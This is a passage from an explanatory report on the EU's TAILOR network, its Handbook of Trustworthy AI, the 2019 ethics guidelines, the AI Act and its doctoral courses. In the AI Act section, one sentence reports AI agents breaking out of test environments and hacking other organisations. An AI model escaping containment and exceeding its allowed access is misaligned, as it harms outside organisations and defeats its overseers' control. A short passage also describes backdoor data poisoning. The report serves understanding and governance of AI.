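# The TAILOR Handbook of Trustworthy AI and the TAILOR network's training and exchange programmes

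## The TAILOR network and the EU's idea of trustworthy AI

TAILOR was a network of European research centres that worked on the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI from September 2020 to August 2024. The European Union funded it under its Horizon 2020 research programme, and Fredrik Heintz, an AI researcher at Linköping University in Sweden, coordinated it. Its full title was "Foundations of Trustworthy AI – Integrating Reasoning, Learning and Optimization". Alongside its research, the network wrote a free online encyclopedia called the Handbook of Trustworthy AI, planned a shared curriculum for doctoral students, held three summer schools, and paid for research visits and workshops. The phrase "trustworthy AI" came from ethics guidelines that a group of experts, including Heintz, wrote for the European Commission in 2019.

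### Partners, money and dates

The Commission picked TAILOR in March 2020 as one of four networks of AI research centres under the ICT-48 funding call. The others were AI4Media (AI and the media), ELISE (machine learning) and HumanE-AI Net (AI that strengthens human intelligence), and a fifth project, VISION, coordinated the four. Linköping University (2020) put the budget for all five at 50 million euros. An even split would be 10 million each, which is a rough guide to the size of TAILOR's grant.

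More than 130 universities and organisations applied to join. Heintz said at the time that partners were chosen for quality, but also to cover the whole range of expertise and the whole of Europe. The March 2020 announcement gave the total as 55 partners from 20 countries. Linköping University's *TAILOR* page and the project's report on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, both give the later figure of 54. Most partners were research centres, and a few were large companies. About 100 other laboratories joined as network members without being full partners. CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable* lists 58 participants, partly because it includes affiliated bodies that did some of the work without signing the grant agreement.

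TAILOR ran for 48 months, from September 2020 to 31 August 2024. The University of Oxford's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* page and Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *TAILOR* record both give that end date. Two other sources have the project ending in 2023, after 36 months. The AI-on-Demand Platform's *TAILOR* listing gives 31 August 2023 (and misdates the start to 2021), and the Arctic Green Computing group's *TAILOR* page, from a network member in Norway, gives 2020 to 2023. The earlier date doesn't fit TAILOR's own schedule on the front page of the Handbook, which has the second version due in month 46, or June 2024.

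The pandemic probably explains the extra year. For the first 18 months, to February 2022, nobody could travel, and the partners held no project meetings in person. They still published more than 100 scientific articles in that time, according to CORDIS, over 50 of them in top-rated venues. Just over 14, about one in seven, had authors from two or more partners. That figure is low, and it matters most because the network's purpose was to get separate groups working together, but it covers only the period when collaboration was hardest.

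### Learning, optimisation and reasoning

TAILOR's scientific thesis was that trustworthy AI requires combining machine learning, optimisation and reasoning. Machine learning extracts patterns from examples. A program that has processed thousands of labelled X-rays, for instance, can flag fractures in new ones. Optimisation searches for the best option within given limits, such as the delivery route that burns the least fuel and still reaches every customer before noon. Reasoning here means deriving conclusions from facts and rules that someone has written down. Given the rule that nobody on drug A may take drug B, and the fact that a patient is on drug A, a program can conclude that the patient may not take drug B.

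Learning, reasoning and optimisation each have a weakness that another might cover. A learned model can handle messy data such as images, but its answers are hard to explain. A reasoning system can show every step, but people have to supply the rules, and rules for recognising a fracture are very hard to write. An optimiser's plan is the best only for the goal and numbers it is given. A hospital, for example, could use a learned model to predict how many patients will arrive next week, an optimiser to draw up the staff roster from that prediction, and a reasoning system to check the roster against working-time law and identify the rule that any forbidden shift would break.

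The *TAILOR* page of ZHAW, a Swiss university that took part in the network, describes machine reasoning, machine learning and optimisation as largely separate communities working on different aspects of trustworthy AI. Part of the plan was to bring them into one network.

The theoretical half is worded more strongly than its argument supports. In the project description, the consortium called the integration of the three "the only way" to trustworthiness because none of them would be enough alone. That doesn't follow, since two of the three might be enough, or all three might fall short without something else, such as better testing. The claim is best read as a research bet, written to win a grant and reasonable given how little anyone knew. Heintz was more modest about the state of the field, and in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust* expected people to look back in 50 years and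 find the AI of the day "pretty primitive". Heintz took that as the reason to lay foundations early.

### The 2019 Ethics Guidelines

By the time TAILOR began, "trustworthy AI" had a semi-official definition. The Commission had appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019.

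In the guidelines, trustworthy AI has three components, which a system should meet throughout its life cycle. It should be lawful, complying with all applicable laws and regulations. It should be ethical, respecting ethical principles and values, including where the law is out of date or does not cover an issue. And it should be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system can do harm even when everyone behind it means well. TAILOR's *Trustworthy AI*, the Handbook's entry on the term, keeps this definition and repeats the group's point that each component is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

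The text runs from the abstract to the concrete, as TAILOR's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, another Handbook entry, explains. The first chapter sets out ethical principles that rest on fundamental rights. The second turns them into seven requirements, and the third is a list of questions for checking a system against those requirements. In the summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, the seven come to this:

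- Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions, and a human should keep control of the system, whether by stepping into single decisions, by monitoring it as it runs or by deciding when to use it at all.
- Technical robustness and safety: a system should be secure, accurate and reliable, give reproducible results, and have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
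- Privacy and data governance: whoever runs a system should protect personal data, look after the quality and integrity of the data, and make sure that only people with a legitimate reason get access.
- Transparency: people should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and should be able to get an explanation of its decisions in terms that suit them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make their systems usable by everyone regardless of disability, and involve the people concerned.
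- Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit all human beings, future generations included, without neglecting the environment and other living things.
- Accountability: someone must answer for what a system does, auditors must be able to examine it, and there must be a way to get redress.

Volunteers tested the list of questions between June and December 2019, and the group released a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. Developers and users of AI can use it for self-assessment.

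The guidelines are not legally binding, so a company that ignores them breaks the law only if a separate law covers the same conduct. The group also did not always know how developers could comply. For example, it wanted people to be able to ask for an explanation whenever a system's decision significantly affected their lives, but researchers had no accepted method for producing such explanations. Sabine Theresia Köszegi, a professor at TU Wien and a member of the group, said the work had above all shown the need for more research on the problem. TAILOR set out to fill gaps of this kind.

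### The critics, and the AI Act as a reply

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and the guidelines' best-known critic, sat on the expert group that wrote them. In an opinion piece published the same week as the guidelines (extracts are in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*), Metzinger called them lukewarm, short-sighted and "deliberately vague". Metzinger also rejected the phrase "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy and that good, robust AI will make a dishonest company more effective at being dishonest.

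The complaint that the guidelines are vague is mostly about the removal of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning developer at the retailer Zalando, to draw these up. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI. Industry members then pushed to remove the term. The final text uses neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and refers instead to "tensions" and trade-offs. In March, before the guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) told a panel at the European Parliament that they were "strongly industry-dominated".

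The membership figures lend this some support. Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and lobby associations brought the industry total to 26, or half the group. Klöver and Fanta counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations for consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, made the same objection as Metzinger and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, in particular had got the red lines removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the account of how the text changed comes from members who wanted to keep the red lines.

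Pressure for cuts came from academics as well as industry. The draft's section on long-term risks, such as systems that become independent of human control, shrank to a footnote after the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group over it. Calling the guidelines vague is also too sweeping. Klöver and Fanta, who were critical of the process, found them remarkably concrete compared with earlier codes of conduct, for instance in asking for an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before anyone develops a system. The text does lack prohibitions. Metzinger still thought it the best document of its kind in the world, and later told Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, that the basic European idea was exactly right.

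Metzinger's more serious charge, made in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) and elsewhere, was that companies were "ethics washing", or keeping a debate about ethics going to put off binding law. There was some delay, as the expert group was also supposed to advise on legislation and had suspended that discussion in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines on time.

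The usual reply to the critics is that the guidelines fed into later law. The Commission proposed an AI regulation in 2021, and the EU published the final version, the AI Act, in July 2024. Two of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, name the guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Recital 7* page, common rules for high-risk AI should take them into account. The *Recital 27* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the full text of the other recital, which lists all seven requirements, calls them non-binding, and makes them a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The guidelines did therefore influence the Act, but recitals create no duties of their own, and the seven requirements as such remain optional.

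The Act also restored some of what the group had cut. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. Social scoring is one, and others restrict facial recognition. Police generally may not identify people remotely in real time in public places, and nobody may build face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet. Research on autonomous weapons is not on the list. The bans largely answer the complaint about the missing red lines. They do less to answer the charge of ethics washing, which was about delay, because the first bans took effect almost six years after the guidelines came out.

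As of early December 2026, the Act applies in part. Eight of the bans have been in force since February 2025 and most other rules since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). An amendment in the summer of 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a product (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commission can now also fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of yearly sales. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations.

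### How TAILOR divided the work

Like other EU projects, TAILOR split its work into numbered work packages. Each package had its own deliverables, the outputs that a project must submit by a set month. Much of the effort went into five research programmes, under a roadmap of open problems for 2022 to 2030. The partners drew the roadmap's topics partly from the research packages and partly from workshops with industry and other outside groups. The first three workshops covered the public sector, mobility and healthcare.

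Work package 3, which dealt with trustworthiness itself, produced the Handbook. Its six headings were explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability. These correspond closely to the expert group's requirements, except that human agency and oversight has no heading of its own. Francesca Pratesi of the National Research Council of Italy, who worked on the Handbook, said that the field lacked agreed terms and definitions and that the Handbook was meant to give beginners and specialists a common language.

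The training and collaboration work in work package 9 consisted of exchanges of staff and doctoral students, teaching material, courses and joint supervision of PhDs. TAILOR did some of this with the other ICT-48 networks through the International AI Doctoral Academy, which they founded with VISION. The separate Connectivity Fund paid for research visits and workshops to involve laboratories outside the 54 partners.

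## The Handbook of Trustworthy AI

Pratesi coordinated the Handbook with Umberto Straccia, also of Italy's National Research Council, to give the field the common language it lacked. They noted that researchers had long studied security and privacy but had only recently taken up explainability and sustainability, according to *TAILOR Handbook*, a summary by KInIT, a Slovak institute that took part in the network. They wrote for non-experts, students and researchers. According to CORDIS, Pratesi expected beginners to rely on the summaries and examples, and specialists to follow the links and bibliographies.

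Each entry ends with its authors' names. Salvatore Ruggieri, for example, wrote the fairness chapter, and Tristan Allard wrote the entry on differential privacy. Some authors were outside the TAILOR consortium. The plan was to start from existing definitions wherever possible, and much of the text comes from published work, often by the same people. The entries on pseudonymisation and k-anonymity come from the Elgar Encyclopedia of Law and Data Science (2022), and the safety chapter comes from a 2019 overview of that field.

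The Handbook is a free website made with Jupyter Book, a tool that turns text files into linked web pages. TAILOR describes it as a wiki, but specialists have to ask to contribute. A typical chapter opens with a short summary and an abstract, then covers why the topic matters, existing guidelines, software that can help, and how the terms fit together in a taxonomy. A list of keywords follows, each with a short definition and a link to its own page, which has a longer account and a bibliography. An alphabetical index at the end gives each term's short definition and its place in the book, with separate entries for synonyms.

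### From six dimensions to seven requirements

Version 1 was due in June 2022, month 22 of the project, and version 2 was due two years later. The editors were still updating version 1 shortly after its deadline, since TAILOR's *Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2022), a page from the index, is dated 12 July 2022. Version 1 had one chapter for each of the six research dimensions of work package 3, while version 2 has one for each of the seven requirements in the expert group's guidelines.

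| Version 1 | Version 2 | Notes on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Transparency | Adds traceability and communication |
| Safety and Robustness | Technical Robustness and Safety | Includes ways to evaluate safety, also during normal use |
| Fairness, Equity, and Justice by Design | Diversity, Non-Discrimination, and Fairness | Keeps "justice by design" as a goal |
| Accountability and Reproducibility | Accountability | Still covers reproducibility |
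| Respect for Privacy | Privacy and Data Governance | Still mostly about privacy |
| Sustainability | Societal and Environmental Wellbeing | Adds social topics such as propaganda and emotional attachment to AI |
| None | Human Agency and Oversight | New chapter |

*Explainable AI* was a full chapter in version 1 of the handbook. Most of its text is now in the transparency chapter, along with new passages on traceability (documenting data and decisions so that someone can find the cause of an error) and communication (telling people that they are dealing with an AI system). TAILOR also expanded the keyword list from eight terms to thirteen, including the counterfactual, an explanation of what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise.

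The only wholly new chapter, *Human Agency and Oversight*, is thin. Pratesi and Luciano Siebert adapted it from the 2019 guidelines, knew of no software to recommend, and listed two keywords. Its most useful part concerns Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems. Drawing on published criticism, Pratesi and Siebert point out that the article gives little detail on what human overseers must do. An overseer could therefore argue that the article doesn't apply to them and that the system's designers are responsible.

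The editors admit that topics with matching titles may differ in coverage. They wrote more about privacy than about data governance, more about the sustainability of AI than about societal wellbeing, and more about post-hoc explanation than about transparency. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of a decision made by a model that nobody can read directly. The editors say they want the field to move toward models simple enough to read, which seems inconsistent with their own emphasis on post-hoc explanation.

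By a count of terms, the gap on wellbeing is narrower than the admission suggests. TAILOR's *Societal and Environmental Wellbeing* has nine keywords on energy and computing and eight on social effects. But its abstract and background section deal only with sustainability, and it opens with the same words as *Sustainability* in version 1. The social entries also look hastily added. For instance, the claim that human-like AI leads users to form emotional bonds has a reference number that points to a paper on sustainable AI.

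### How deep the entries go

The depth of an entry depends heavily on who wrote it. In TAILOR's *Fairness, Equity, and Justice by Design*, Ruggieri counts more than 20 definitions of fairness in computer science and sorts the remedies for unfairness by the stage at which they act. A bank with a biased lending model could clean the bias out of its training data, build a fairness measure into the learning algorithm, correct the finished model, or adjust only the model's predictions, for instance by approving applicants who fall just short. Adjusting predictions also works on old software that the bank cannot replace. TAILOR's *Grounds of Discrimination*, an entry on one of the chapter's keywords, is close to a research survey, with more than 20 references. It even covers how social media sites bias their data by letting users identify only as male or female.

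The safety chapter covers more topics in less detail. In TAILOR's *Safety and Robustness*, José Hernández-Orallo and three co-authors split alignment into two problems: deciding which values AI systems should follow, and getting the systems to follow them. Their paragraph on data poisoning describes an attacker who tampers with training data to plant a "backdoor", so that the model works normally until a chosen input makes it fail. The paragraph explains what the attack is, but not how to detect it.

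The transparency chapter has the best teaching example. Researchers trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the program answered "wolf" whenever it found snow or a light background, regardless of the animal. An explanation that highlights the parts of the picture behind the answer exposes the fault. TAILOR's *Explainable AI*, now a short entry in version 2, is at the other extreme, with almost the same paragraph appearing twice in a row.

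### A worked example from the privacy chapter

Suppose a clinic wants to publish its patients' diagnoses for research. It replaces each name with a code and locks away the list that links the two, a process called pseudonymisation. In the invented table below, the first four columns show the result, and the last two show coarser values that the clinic could publish instead of the exact birth years and postcodes.

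| Code | Birth year | Postcode | Diagnosis | Coarser birth year | Coarser postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | 1984 | 5601 | Asthma | 1980–1989 | 560* |
| R7 | 1986 | 5604 | Diabetes | 1980–1989 | 560* |
| T1 | 1989 | 5609 | Migraine | 1980–1989 | 560* |
| B9 | 1951 | 7213 | Heart failure | 1950–1959 | 721* |
| M4 | 1955 | 7218 | Heart failure | 1950–1959 | 721* |
| W6 | 1958 | 7211 | Heart failure | 1950–1959 | 721* |

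Anna's neighbour knows that Anna is a patient, was born in 1984 and lives in postcode 5601. Only row K3 matches, so the neighbour learns that Anna has asthma without seeing the locked list. Birth year and postcode are quasi-identifiers, details that do not name anyone but can identify a person when combined with outside knowledge.

TAILOR's *Pseudonymization* takes its definition from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Nobody should be able to attribute pseudonymized data to a person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. The holder often needs to link the pseudonyms back to people. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, gives the example of an app whose quality-control staff see only pseudonyms. If they need to tell a user something, they pass the pseudonym and the message to a team that holds the full records and can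 contact the user.

Stronger codes wouldn't have helped Anna, because her neighbour didn't use the code. The clinic could compute each code from the name with a hash function, which is easy to run and practically impossible to reverse. An attacker could still run the function on every name in a phone book and compare the results, so adding a secret key to the calculation is safer.

k-anonymity deals with the quasi-identifiers. In TAILOR's *k-anonymity*, a table qualifies if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. The clinic can get there by making values coarser or by leaving some out. With the coarser columns its table is 3-anonymous, and the neighbour now finds three candidates with three different diagnoses. The price is precision, since a researcher can no longer compare postcode 5601 with 5609. The practical problem is to find the smallest change that gives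 enough protection.

The older patients are still exposed. In a homogeneity attack, someone who knows that Karl was born in 1955 and lives in 7218 cannot tell which of three rows is his, but learns that he has heart failure because all three patients have it. In a background knowledge attack, the attacker uses other facts to rule out diagnoses. If the neighbour knows that Anna has neither diabetes nor migraine, only asthma is left. A second publication can also reveal a diagnosis. If another hospital that treated Anna publishes its own 3-anonymous table, and asthma is the only diagnosis that her groups in the two tables share, an attacker can infer that she has asthma.

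(The Handbook's own example makes the first two points with nine patients, but the birth dates are wrong. Neither the date for "Alice" nor the one for "Bob" matches any patient of the right sex.)

Differential privacy puts the guarantee on the published result instead of the table. In TAILOR's *Differential Privacy*, Allard explains the idea as a promise that the result will be more or less the same whether or not any one person's data went in. The simplest form is TAILOR's *ε-Differential Privacy*, where the number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible results,

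P[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ A]

At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5%. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so the guarantee is much weaker.

Suppose someone asks the clinic how many patients have heart failure. The true answer is 3 with Karl's record and 2 without it. The clinic adds random noise x to the answer, drawn from a Laplace distribution with probability density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). For any published answer y, the ratio of the density with Karl's record to the density without it is e^(ε(|y − 2| − |y − 3|)). The distances from y to 2 and from y to 3 differ by at most 1, so the ratio never exceeds e^ε, as the definition requires.

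The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1, which makes a count of six patients useless but hardly affects a count of 100,000. Each further answer weakens the guarantee by a limited amount, since two answers at ε each are at worst equivalent to one at 2ε. K-anonymity sets no such limit on what an attacker can gain from two tables. Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. If an accurate count shows that nearly everyone in Karl's postcode has heart failure, a neighbour can guess Karl's diagnosis whether or not Karl is in the data.

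Allard calls differential privacy a de facto standard among academics and lists the US Census Bureau, Google and Apple among its users. A survey had counted more than 200 variants of it by 2020. One of the oldest adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the formula to allow for rare failures.

TAILOR's *Respect for Privacy*, from version 1 of the handbook, is sounder in its mathematics than in its terminology. It contains two incompatible definitions of anonymous data. In the abstract, anonymisation removes any possibility of identifying a person, even with additional information. In the keyword list, data are anonymous if it is "reasonably hard" to attribute them to someone. The GDPR is closer to the keyword list, because it considers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The handbook was meant to supply common definitions and should have used only one here, because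 the choice determines whether data protection law covers the clinic's 3-anonymous table.

### Conflicts between the requirements

The handbook covers each aspect of trustworthiness in a separate chapter, but a measure that serves one aspect can damage another. A developer could therefore follow each chapter's advice in turn and still end up with a bad system.

In the clinic example, the noise added for privacy at ε = 0.1 typically shifts a count by about 14 people, whatever the size of the group. That is an error of 0.03% for a majority of 50,000 but 28% for a minority of 50. A health authority that plans services from these figures would serve the minority worse because of the privacy measure. Explanations can also conflict with privacy. One method in the transparency chapter explains a model by showing typical records from its data, which in a medical model are patients' records.

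Data collection is a third case, where the Handbook's privacy and fairness chapters give conflicting advice and neither mentions the conflict. Version 1's privacy chapter strongly recommends collecting only the personal data needed for a purpose. The fairness chapter refers readers to EU guidelines on collecting more and better data on equality, since nobody can check whether a hiring program disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it.

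The TAILOR Handbook of Trustworthy AI acknowledges some conflicts. The privacy chapter opens with the dilemma of protecting individuals while learning useful things about a population. The transparency chapter repeats the expert group's warning that making a system easier to explain may make it less accurate, but gives no method for deciding how much accuracy to give up. Hernández-Orallo and co-authors go furthest, reserving one of their seven categories of AI safety for its overlap with ethics, security and privacy. They argue that protecting people from a system also requires protecting the system from attackers.

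This matters a great deal to a developer, though not much to someone looking up a term. A chapter on conflicts between the requirements would have added more than some of the entries on computing infrastructure.

### Law, language models and AI agents

*The Ethical and Legal Framework*, by Pratesi and Straccia, covers only Europe and relies mainly on the 2019 guidelines and the AI Act. It cites the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved on 13 March 2024, four months before the EU published the final law, so readers will need another source for the current rules and their dates. The restriction to Europe applies only to law, as several chapters also cite guidance from the United States, Britain and international standards bodies.

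The handbook discusses large language models mainly for their effects on society. The wellbeing chapter covers users' emotional attachment to systems such as ChatGPT, the false statements that AI systems present as fact, and cheap mass propaganda. It cites a finding that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, could write text as persuasive as existing covert propaganda, and recommends that platforms have effective ways to identify AI-generated material.

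The chapters on transparency, human oversight and wellbeing have no keyword for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The gap is most serious for oversight. Pratesi and Siebert repeat the guidelines' point that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and that less oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance. They do not apply this to software that takes hundreds of steps between human checks. The safety chapter is older but more helpful here. Under negative side effects, it describes an agent that breaks other systems or uses up resources because nobody specified that it shouldn't.

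The Handbook's age is part of the explanation. The human oversight chapter cites a web page consulted on 20 May 2024, so it was finished on that day or later, around the deadline for version 2. Pratesi had spoken of the Handbook's "living nature", but a book on this subject needs regular revision to fit that description.

### Circulation

TAILOR turned the main chapters into a series of short videos, which AI-on-Demand Platform's *Video Series* (2023) announced that December. Other organisations publicised the Handbook itself. Adra, a European association for AI, data and robotics, reprinted part of the abstract in its announcement, *Handbook of Trustworthy AI*, and KInIT wrote its own summary of the six original chapters. These announcements show that the Handbook reached other organisations' websites, but not whether anyone taught or worked from it.

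The Handbook's source files are on the Italian research council's server, where TAILOR lists 130 saved changes but no open issues, no proposed edits and no stars, which users give to projects they like. These counts are weak evidence about readership, because readers of the website have no reason to visit the files. They suggest, though, that outside specialists weren't using the server to offer corrections.

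Some of the book's publicity is also out of date. AI4Europe's *The TAILOR Handbook of Trustworthy AI* still describes version 1, as a book to be consolidated later. The old chapters also remain online at their original addresses, so a reader looking for "Explainable AI" may find either the full chapter from version 1 or the short entry from version 2.

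## The doctoral curriculum and the open course material

TAILOR planned a shared curriculum for doctoral students at its partner universities, and free online courses on the same subjects. It published two short courses and the groundwork for the curriculum, but apparently not the curriculum itself. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach of the University of Bristol led this work and began by finding out what the partners already taught.

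### What the partners already taught

Sokol and Flach compiled *Mapping of AI-oriented PhD programmes at TAILOR partners* mostly from the web, by searching for structured doctoral training in AI, such as taught courses and programmes that admit students in groups, and by going through the partners' websites. They then sent the partners a form asking for corrections and missing programmes, and emailed those they still knew too little about. The survey was due in May 2021, and the AI-on-Demand Platform announced it that July.

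Ten of the 54 partners were out of scope. Eight were companies, including Volkswagen and Bosch, and the other two were the Luxembourg Institute of Health and the Dutch statistics office. Sokol and Flach reported relevant training at all of the other 44, and found it broader and more varied than they had expected. The University of Pisa's data science PhD offered more than 60 courses, from web mining to neurogenomics. Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, offered five courses, four of them on language and speech.

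Some of that unevenness comes from the method, because partners describe themselves in different ways. The entry for EPFL in Lausanne mainly lists course codes, while the one for the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence mainly lists research departments. The University of Trento's entry includes weather radar and a course called "Theater teaches innovation". Italy's national PhD in AI appears twice, in detail under La Sapienza in Rome and as a short note marked "TBC" under Pisa.

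The searches also covered only pages in English. Courses taught in other languages counted, but a programme advertised only in Polish could have been missed unless the partner reported it, and Sokol and Flach don't say how many partners replied. The survey focused on structured training, so it left out what students learn directly from a supervisor. Promotional pages also rarely show how many students take a course. The survey is good evidence that there was plenty of existing training to build on, but it is a poor basis for ranking the partners.

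### A forest of topics

In an appendix, Sokol and Flach proposed organising the curriculum as a "topic forest". Each of the seven trees covers one area of AI: statistics, machine learning, data science, robotics, perception (images, sound and text), knowledge representation and reasoning, and human–AI interaction. A tree's branches lead through the topics in its area. A student earns a badge for each completed stage of a branch and a special badge at the end.

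Application themes such as healthcare or finance run across the trees. A programme in medical imaging, for instance, could combine core badges from several trees with its own units. Each badge sets only the minimum training, and universities can add to it. Teachers could also use the trees to plan a course, a seminar series or a summer school.

Optimisation, one of the three fields that TAILOR existed to combine, has no tree. Fairness, safety and ethics have none either, and appear as interdisciplinary themes. Sokol and Flach called the list work in progress, but the omissions are odd for a network whose full title includes both trustworthy AI and optimisation.

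Suppose Marta, a doctoral student, wants to use patient records to predict who will return to hospital. She chooses the data science tree, the only one with a sequence of stages, which Sokol and Flach took from DEDS, a European doctoral programme in data engineering. The first stage is governance, where she learns who may use the records and for what. In storage and processing, she sets up a database that can handle ten years of admissions. In preparation, she reconciles the different codes that two hospitals use for the same illness. The last stage is analysis, where she builds and tests her model. Finishing this stage earns her the special badge. Because she works with personal data, her programme should also require training in privacy, anonymisation and secure processing.

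If Marta then visits a laboratory in another country, her hosts can see from her badges what she has studied. The badges are useful only if her hosts trust them, and the proposal doesn't specify who would award them or how anyone would test her.

Sokol and Flach identified another problem: how finely to divide the topics. Their examples of badges are data management, AI ethics and Bayesian deep learning, and the last is far narrower than the other two. If one badge covers all of preparation, Marta's hosts can't tell whether she has ever dealt with missing data. But making every course a badge would produce more than 40 from EPFL's list alone, few of which would match anything taught in Pisa. Sokol and Flach left the question for the next deliverable, a proposal for the joint curriculum.

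That proposal was due in February 2022, and in November 2021 TAILOR (2021) was still inviting ideas for it from partners and outsiders. There seems to be no published version. TAILOR's table of training deliverables links to a report for the survey but not to one for the curriculum. This is weak evidence, because the site's latest news dates from November 2021 and TAILOR may have given the Commission a report without publicising it. Either way, a university that wanted to adopt the curriculum would have only the appendix to work from.

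### The doctoral academy

The International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), TAILOR's joint project with the other ICT-48 networks, was a more lasting result. It aimed to give doctoral students access to expertise across Europe and to attract more of them, according to CORDIS. Its members are organisations that offer doctoral or postdoctoral study themselves, as L24.lt's *Vilnius University becomes a full-fledged member of the International Artificial Intelligence Doctoral Academy* explains. AIDA therefore supplements its members' own programmes.

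AIDA was still active in 2026, two years after TAILOR ended. In the University of Debrecen's *AIDA AICET 2026*, a call for participation, AIDA and the university invited students to a summer school in Hungary from 24 to 28 August. The fee was 240 euros, or 180 for AIDA students. The programme was more commercial than anything in the topic forest, with full-day Nvidia workshops on AI agents and a course in digital marketing. It also included a talk on teams of humans and AI by Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University, a TAILOR partner. The call is good evidence that AIDA still organises events, but not of how many students it reaches.

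### One text, three formats

For the course material, Sokol and Flach wanted to avoid correcting the same content in several places. Researchers often copy much of a paper into slides and a notebook of runnable code, and then have to make every later correction in all three. *You Only Write Thrice* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) proposes keeping a single source text and using software to generate the different formats from it.

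The author writes in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings, tables and formulas, and puts any program code in the same file. Tags on each passage set which formats it appears in. A lecturer might write a definition, a long explanation and ten lines of code that draw a chart. The software can turn that file into a web page with everything on it, slides with only the definition and the chart, and a notebook where students can change and rerun the code. When the lecturer corrects a number, GitHub, the website that stores the file and its history, rebuilds all three. Reviewers can also comment there, much as programmers do on each other's code.

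This was TAILOR's "training platform", deliverable 9.3, a way to make courses rather than a place to take them. In *Training Platform Beta*, Sokol and Flach called their example a bare-bones proof of concept. They acknowledged that the platform was less powerful than LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use, and expected add-ons to be slow to write and buggy at first. Their online exhibit offers the paper itself as a web document, slides and a notebook. The web version uses Jupyter Book, as does the Handbook.

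### Two demonstrator courses

The platform was meant to help partners write MOOCs (massive open online courses), which were due in August 2023 as deliverable 9.4. TAILOR's table has no report for that deliverable either. However, a website offers two short courses that are probably the deliverable under another name. The site's address used to contain "mooc", and its home page describes the courses as part of a deliverable, without giving a number. A sample file in the guide to making the courses is dated July 2024, the month before TAILOR ended.

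Both courses came from Bristol, and the home page calls them demonstrators. This falls well short of the plan for partners across the network to write courses. The two courses still work as teaching material, and they are free.

*Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* explains how to choose when some mistakes are worse than others. Miquel Perello Nieto wrote it from scratch in Quarto, a publishing tool that produces several formats from one text. Readers can move sliders to set how bad each outcome is and watch the best decision change, and the code runs in their browser. There are four videos of about nine minutes each, recorded at home on an ordinary laptop.

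The second course, *Classifier Calibration*, began as LaTeX slides by Flach, which were harder to convert. *New Ways of Publishing*, TAILOR's guide to how the courses were made, describes each repair. The first automatic conversion produced headings with nothing under them because the converter couldn't interpret the slides' custom commands. Figures came out in the wrong format and size, and some equations needed correcting by hand. Flach recorded the videos at the Universitat Politècnica de València, another partner. The course still has a few faults, such as a quiz item on calibration maps that has the wrong question above its answer.

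The guide is useful partly because it records these failures. Most lecturers have old slides, so they would have to do a lot of manual work before they could benefit from writing material only once. The guide's front page still labels it a near-final draft under review.

### What the calibration course teaches

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as spam and genuine email, and many also give a probability. Flach's original slides for *Classifier Calibration, Why and How?* have the subtitle "No Trustworthy Machine Learning Without It". He argues that we can trust such a program only if its probabilities match how often things happen.

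Flach and Perello Nieto, in *Classifier Calibration*, make this precise. Let p̂(X) be the predicted probability that case X is positive, and let Y be 1 if it really is. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value p that it predicts,

P(Y = 1 | p̂(X) = p) = p

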